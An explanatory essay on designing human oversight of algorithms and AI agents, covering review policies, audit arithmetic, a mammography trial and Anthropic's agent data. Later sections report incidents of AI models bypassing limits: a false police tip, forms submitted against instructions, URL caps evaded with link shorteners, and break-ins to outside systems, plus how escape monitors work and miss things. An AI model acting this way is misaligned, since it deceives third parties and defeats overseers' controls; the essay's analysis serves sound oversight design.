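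The review was worthless even if the program was right about the codes. Comparing two codes takes no medical training, and the doctor could have added something only by reading the file, which she did not open. She was not correcting mistakes, and she knew too little about the patient to explain the decision. Her signature only satisfied the rule and made her responsible for the denial.

California's SB 1120, passed in 2024, has barred software since January 2025 from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A doctor or other licensed professional competent in the relevant field must make that decision, and must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. Software can still approve care by itself, so the law requires a human reviewer only where a mistake would hurt the patient.

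The law sets no minimum review time, which is probably wise, since some cases are simple and a doctor can let the time run out while doing something else. A regulator could check whether the doctor opened the record, and ask another doctor to decide a sample of the cases again. The law also doesn't cover the many employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves, because federal law largely shields their plans from state insurance rules. Other states are moving in the same direction. Washington passed a law in 2026 that will require physicians to review algorithmic decisions, according to the Social Science Research Council.

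### Forty-one policies

Cigna's doctors were an extreme case, but the policy researcher Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that the problem is general. Of the 41 policies he reviewed, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress that officials may depart from its advice, and 7 ask for "meaningful" human input.

A government agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a reviewer who does very little. The experiments on reviewers found that officials who are free to depart from a program's advice often do so in the wrong cases. A requirement for meaningful input has the right aim, but it assumes that people can recognise the program's mistakes if the rules tell them to. Green concluded that people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect of them.

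He also objects that the policies do harm by making flawed systems look safe. An agency can adopt a program without having to defend it, because an official has the last word. If the program causes harm, the agency and its supplier can blame the official. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, likewise describes human review as the default safeguard in American government and finds its promise politically reassuring but doubtful.

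Green would require the agency to show that using an algorithm for the decision is appropriate and to give evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the system without approval. Nevada, for example, would have to test whether referees with five minutes for each ruling notice mistakes in the drafts.

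Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight easily fails but treat this as a design problem. They describe layers of oversight, in which one person might correct individual outputs, others watch for patterns over weeks and redesign the system, and compliance officers enforce the rules. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm rarer or less severe. Green's institutional review would fit among the outer layers, so their disagreement with him is mainly about how much to expect from the person looking at individual cases.

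Evidence from Michigan offers some support for that person. Crootof and colleagues report that 44 percent of the state's unemployment fraud findings were wrong when a person reviewed them, less than half the error rate of the computer system alone. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. If the reviewers did account for the difference, removing them without fixing the program would have made the findings much less accurate. But a process is not safe when 44 percent of its fraud findings are wrong, which is Green's point.

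The demand for proof could also protect bad human decisions. Few agencies have had to prove that their officials decide well, so a program might fail a test on which the existing process would do even worse. Public approval doesn't guarantee good decisions either. Huq describes how Flint, Michigan, stopped using a program that was very good at finding defective water pipes and, under pressure from residents, went back to human choices that found far fewer. Green's proposal would be fairer if agencies had to compare the program, the program with a reviewer, and current practice on the same cases.

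An agency can collect much of that evidence without putting claimants at risk. It can run the program on cases that officials are still deciding themselves, keep its answers out of the decisions, and have independent experts judge a sample. Some reviewers could then work through copies of the same files with the program's answers in front of them, which would measure how well people correct the program. To learn whether claimants feel that anyone has listened to them, the agency would have to ask them.

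## Where can people be placed when they cannot check every decision?

An agency that has measured how well its reviewers correct its program must still decide which cases they will read. The bank faces the same choice once its program makes thousands of decisions a day. It can use its officers' time in six main ways, and it can combine them.

| Arrangement | What the officer does | When |
|---|---|---|
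| Limits set in advance | Decides what the program may never do | Before any application arrives |
| Approval of costly or irreversible actions | Approves or refuses only those | Before each one takes effect |
| Review of uncertain cases | Decides the applications the program is unsure of | Before the decision |
| Random audit | Rechecks decisions picked by chance | Usually afterwards |
| Stop control | Halts the program | While it runs |
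| Appeal | Reconsiders a decision when the applicant objects | After the applicant learns of it |

### Four reviewers and 10,000 decisions

Suppose a program makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 1 percent of them, or 100, wrong. Four reviewers working seven hours each could spend about ten seconds on every decision, or eight minutes each on 210 of them.

Suppose a reviewer catches 10 percent of mistakes when spending ten seconds on each decision, and 70 percent when spending eight minutes. The first figure is a little below the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers refused dangerous commands. Suppose also that the bank can rank decisions by risk, and that the 210 riskiest contain 30 of the 100 mistakes.

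| How the reviewers spend the day | Mistakes in what they read | Mistakes they catch |
|---|---|---|
| Skim all 10,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Study a random 210 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Study the 210 riskiest | 30 | 21 |

The skim looks better than the random sample, but hurried reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly overturn one sound decision in 1,000, they add about ten errors a day, and their review has no net benefit.

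Studying the riskiest decisions works best here only because the ranking is good. To beat the skim, the pile has to contain more than 14 of the 100 mistakes, about seven times as many as a random pile would. The ranking should also account for how much a mistake would cost. A \$500,000 loan with a 1 percent chance of being wrong puts \$5,000 at risk on average, while a \$10,000 loan with a 20 percent chance puts only \$2,000 at risk.

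The random sample is nearly useless for catching mistakes, but it lets the bank estimate how many there are. In 20 working days, the reviewers would study 4,200 random decisions and find about 29 mistakes. After allowing for the 30 percent they miss, the bank could estimate that the program errs about 1 percent of the time, and probably between 0.6 and 1.4 percent. The bank can't get that figure from the other two methods. It can't use the 21 mistakes found in the riskiest pile to estimate how many are in the 9,790 decisions nobody read. If reviewers find ten mistakes by skimming, they may have caught a tenth of 100 mistakes or half of 20.

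Suppose fraudsters learn to write applications that the program approves with high confidence. This adds 200 mistakes a day, all low in the ranking. The reviewers of the riskiest pile still find 21 a day, and their managers see nothing unusual. Reviewers of a random 210 would find about 22 mistakes in a five-day week, up from 7.

The bank can get most of this protection while catching only slightly fewer mistakes. If the reviewers studied the 170 riskiest decisions and a random 40, and the 170 contained 26 mistakes, they would catch about 18 a day instead of 21. The smaller sample gives a rougher estimate, but if the error rate trebled, it would turn up about 17 mistakes in a month instead of 6.

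### One reader or two

The strongest evidence for allocating human attention by risk comes from breast screening. In a traditional programme, two breast radiologists read every mammogram, and these specialists are in short supply, according to Lund University. In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI system marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them read it. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to the usual two readers without AI.

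Kohli (2026), in *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening*, describes early results in which radiologists had 44 percent less reading to do and found 29 percent more cancers. That reduction in reading would be expected if about one examination in eight had two readers and the rest had one.

Finding more cancers at screening doesn't prove that fewer were missed, so the main outcome was the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the final figures in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (2026).

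| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Interval cancers that were invasive | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity (share of all cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers set out to show that the AI arrangement was no more than 20 percent worse. The ratio of the two interval rates was 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the arrangement narrowly passed. Kohli's article reports a 12 percent reduction, which overstates the result because the confidence interval also includes an 18 percent increase. The gain in sensitivity is better established. It held for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. This eases the worry that many of the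 extra detections might be growths that would never have done harm.

In MASAI, the AI both helped decide how many radiologists read each examination and marked the images, and the trial can't separate the two effects. The saving in work must come mostly from giving most women a single reader, while the extra cancers found may come mostly from the marks. The trial does not support leaving examinations unread, because at least one radiologist looked at every one. A programme that already uses one reader would have no second reading to save.

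The radiologists' results give some reason for optimism about people. Fewer than 1 woman in 100 had cancer, which made cancer about as rare as the mistakes in the 10,000 decisions, yet two radiologists without AI found nearly three-quarters of the cancers. Trained people with enough time can find rare things, although these radiologists were looking for cancer and not for a machine's errors. According to AJMC, Gommers said the saving could free radiologists for other clinical work and might shorten patients' waiting times.

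### Leaving the uncertain cases to people

Agarwal and colleagues used their fact-checking experiment to work out which cases should go to a person. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. GPT-4o, now an old model, had estimated the probability that each statement was true, without web access. The researchers adjusted these estimates against known answers so that, for example, about 80 percent of statements scored 0.8 were true.

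If the AI decides alone, it is right with probability $x$ or $1-x$, whichever is larger. Let $V(x)$ be the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see $x$. To get the most right answers, a designer should send a statement to a person only if

$$V(x) > \max(x,\ 1-x)$$

In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. When the AI's estimate was 0.5, they were right 62 percent of the time, while the AI could do no better than chance. They were more accurate than the AI only when its estimate was between 0.33 and 0.69. Outside that range, they would have done better by following it. The researchers then tested several arrangements on new participants.

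| Who decides | Statements classified correctly |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

The last arrangement also took less than half as much human time as having people judge everything with the AI's help. Gaube and colleagues distinguish handover, in which a person takes over where the machine reaches its limits, from synergy, in which the two together outperform either alone. Here nearly all the gain came from handover. Showing people the AI's estimate in the uncertain cases added 0.2 points, which could be due to chance.

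The gain shrinks as the AI improves. In an August 2026 revision of the paper, the researchers replaced GPT-4o's estimates with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model with web access. The share of statements that should go to people fell from 45.5 to 13.9 percent, and the advantage over full automation fell from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. If people had to decide every statement with the AI's help, accuracy would be 83.0 percent, against 86.4 percent for the AI alone. The researchers calculated these figures on the assumption that people would respond to the new model's estimates as they had to the old one's. When they rechecked 20 of Sol's apparent errors, 12 came from wrong or ambiguous answers in the database, so its true accuracy is probably higher than its score.

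This arrangement needs a program whose confidence is accurate, and the designer can check that only against cases with known answers. The bank has few of those for refusals. The arrangement also doesn't catch mistakes the program makes with confidence. If people are right about two-thirds of the time on the statements Sol would leave to them, roughly two-thirds of the remaining errors are in statements that no person would see. A random audit is the way to find those errors.

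### Approving only what cannot be undone

Most actions an AI agent takes are easy to reverse. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used Claude to classify nearly a million actions by agents that the company's customers had built. Only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. If users had to approve only those, an agent that took 1,000 steps would interrupt its user about 8 times. Of 10,000 actions, 80 would need approval, and the four reviewers could spend eight minutes on each in less than half their workday.

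Somebody or something then has to sort the actions correctly, which is hard. Deleting a file is harmless if a backup exists but may be disastrous if it doesn't, and the agent may not know whether one does. Thresholds based on cost can also miss harm that is spread across several actions. If payments above \$10,000 need approval, two payments of \$9,000 go through without it. Knight Capital's router did its damage through millions of trades, few of which would have looked alarming alone.

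Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields such as banking, aviation and defence. They propose that an agent's authority should match the testing, containment and human oversight around it, since too much authority is dangerous and too little causes needless delay. Nobody has yet tested this hypothesis quantitatively, but it explains why one approval rule won't suit every agent. A programming agent confined to a copy of the code needs fewer approvals than one that can change a live website.

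### Users who approve less and interrupt more

Some users of Claude Code have already stopped approving individual actions and have the program approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions do this in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeds 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn is a stretch of work from the moment Claude starts until it stops. Half last less than about 45 seconds, but a few run for more than 45 minutes.)

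Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people oversee the agent. Newcomers check each step in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong. On this view, good oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters".

There are less flattering explanations for the figures, some of which Anthropic lists. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. The default settings at the time also steered newcomers towards approving everything by hand. Anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day since signing up, so these are heavy users who may have worked differently from the start. The Decoder, summarising the same data, says experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

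Most interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. About a third supply missing technical context or correct the agent. Others happen because Claude is slow or doing too much, or because the user has had enough help. If these proportions are the same for new and experienced users, corrections rise only from under 2 turns in 100 for new users to about 3 for experienced ones. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

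So experienced users almost certainly examine fewer individual actions. They may lose little protection by doing so, since Anthropic's testers approved about six out of seven planted dangerous commands when they had to approve each one. Whether interrupting the agent protects users better is unknown, and finding out would require planting errors in sessions that run without approvals and counting how many users stop the agent in time. Interrupting seems best suited to mistakes that take minutes to develop, such as an agent solving the wrong problem. It cannot stop a command that deletes a database in a fraction of a second, so users who approve actions automatically still need a barrier in front of irreversible ones.

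Claude also stops to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupt it. Like other methods that leave uncertain cases to people, this can fail because Claude may be confident when it is wrong. Anthropic adds that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release, and that the shift may be slower in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

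Anthropic, which sells AI agents, concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because such rules would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. This argument is weaker when an agent's work is hard to test or undo.

### Stopping the machine

A stop control needs a person who notices the trouble, a switch that works at once, and a safe point at which to stop. The last is easy to overlook. A loan program can safely stop between two applications, but stopping a program partway through moving a customer's savings between banks could leave the money in neither account.

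An automatic system can stop a task when people would notice a problem too late. Anthropic described one in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, after several of its models had broken into outside computer systems during tests. A separate program looks for signs that a model is trying to escape its test environment or has unexpectedly gained internet access. It stops the action from taking effect, ends the task and alerts a person, who can then investigate without a deadline, much as traders can during a market halt. False alarms do little harm in a test, since somebody can run it again, but they would do far more in a hospital. The program also detects only the kinds of behaviour its designers had in mind.

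### A limit with a gap in it

Limits set in advance need almost no attention once they are in place, but the people who set them have to foresee the danger. In July 2026 Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invented example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One Philadelphia police page asked for information about an unsolved murder. The model submitted the page's form, claiming to recall "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. The page had described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic thinks the model was making up sample content and not trying to deceive anyone.

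The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the test instructions barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive. The instructions did not mention forms. A list of forbidden actions permits everything its authors forgot. Allowing only listed actions, such as reading pages and following links, would have prevented the false tip even if nobody had thought of police websites, but it would also have prevented a lot of harmless work. That is probably why people so often list forbidden actions instead.

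Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes the tip among several incidents that the company says had minimal effects. In some of them, a limit did cover the case. In one evaluation, researchers told Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted the form several times, apparently because it expected another confirmation page. That instruction depended on how the model read the situation, whereas a test account without permission to submit would have blocked the submissions regardless. Models can also get around technical limits. Anthropic had capped the length of the web addresses that some of its tools would fetch, partly to block attacks, and several models bypassed the cap with free link-shortening services.

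Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* that Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence". When Claude cannot finish a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. Anyone who sets limits for such a model should therefore expect it to run into them, and should test them with tasks it can't complete without breaking one. Anthropic says it is changing its training to make the behaviour less likely. It has also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a cruder limit that is much harder to get around.

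### Appeals and late discoveries

With appeals, the people affected choose which cases the reviewers read. Suppose the program with 10,000 decisions a day refuses 2,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly, and also grants 50 loans it should have refused. If 20 percent of the wrongly refused applicants appeal and 5 percent of the others do, the reviewers receive about 107 appeals, of which 10 are justified. That is about one in 11, compared with one wrong decision in 100 overall. This sorting takes none of the reviewers' time, and applicants may bring evidence that the program never had. Reading the appeals for eight minutes each would still take half of the reviewers' day. The other 90 mistakes would go unreviewed, because 40 of the wrongly refused applicants would not appeal and nobody would complain about getting a loan by mistake.

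The Philadelphia police could not object to the false tip because they did not know about it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* reports that Claude sent the tip on 18 July and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later. Anthropic then stopped the test and added a further check for future ones, and it told the police on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". The tip never reached an investigator because the police website had marked it as spam. The police did not explain why it was marked as spam, and Anthropic could not have counted on that happening.

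A 72-day delay does limited damage when the error happens once. But a lending program that began wrongly refusing 100 more applicants a day would have refused 7,200 by then, and many of them would have borrowed elsewhere at a higher price or lost the house they wanted to buy. Late review can correct the program and compensate some of these people, but it can't restore the time they lost.

Late review also depends on someone deciding to look. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic began searching its past cybersecurity tests only after its competitor OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI's models had broken into another company. Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs and in July reported three cases in which Claude had reached the open internet and got into outside systems. The search missed a set of records. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026),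 the company came across them in August while preparing files for an outside evaluator and found a fourth case, from January.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records. A person spending ten seconds on each would need 1.3 million hours, so a simple scan first looked for signs of internet access, and Claude examined the 9.2 million records it flagged. Anthropic found the same four cases and no others that were as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, but Claude is Anthropic's own model and may share blind spots with the models whose records it read.

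A random audit would not have helped much here, because with four serious cases in 481 million records, a person would have to read about 120 million random records to find one. Random samples suit mistakes that happen every day, like the bank's wrong refusals. For failures as rare as these, organisations have to rely on limits that make the harmful action impossible, and on machines that search the records for known warning signs soon after the event.
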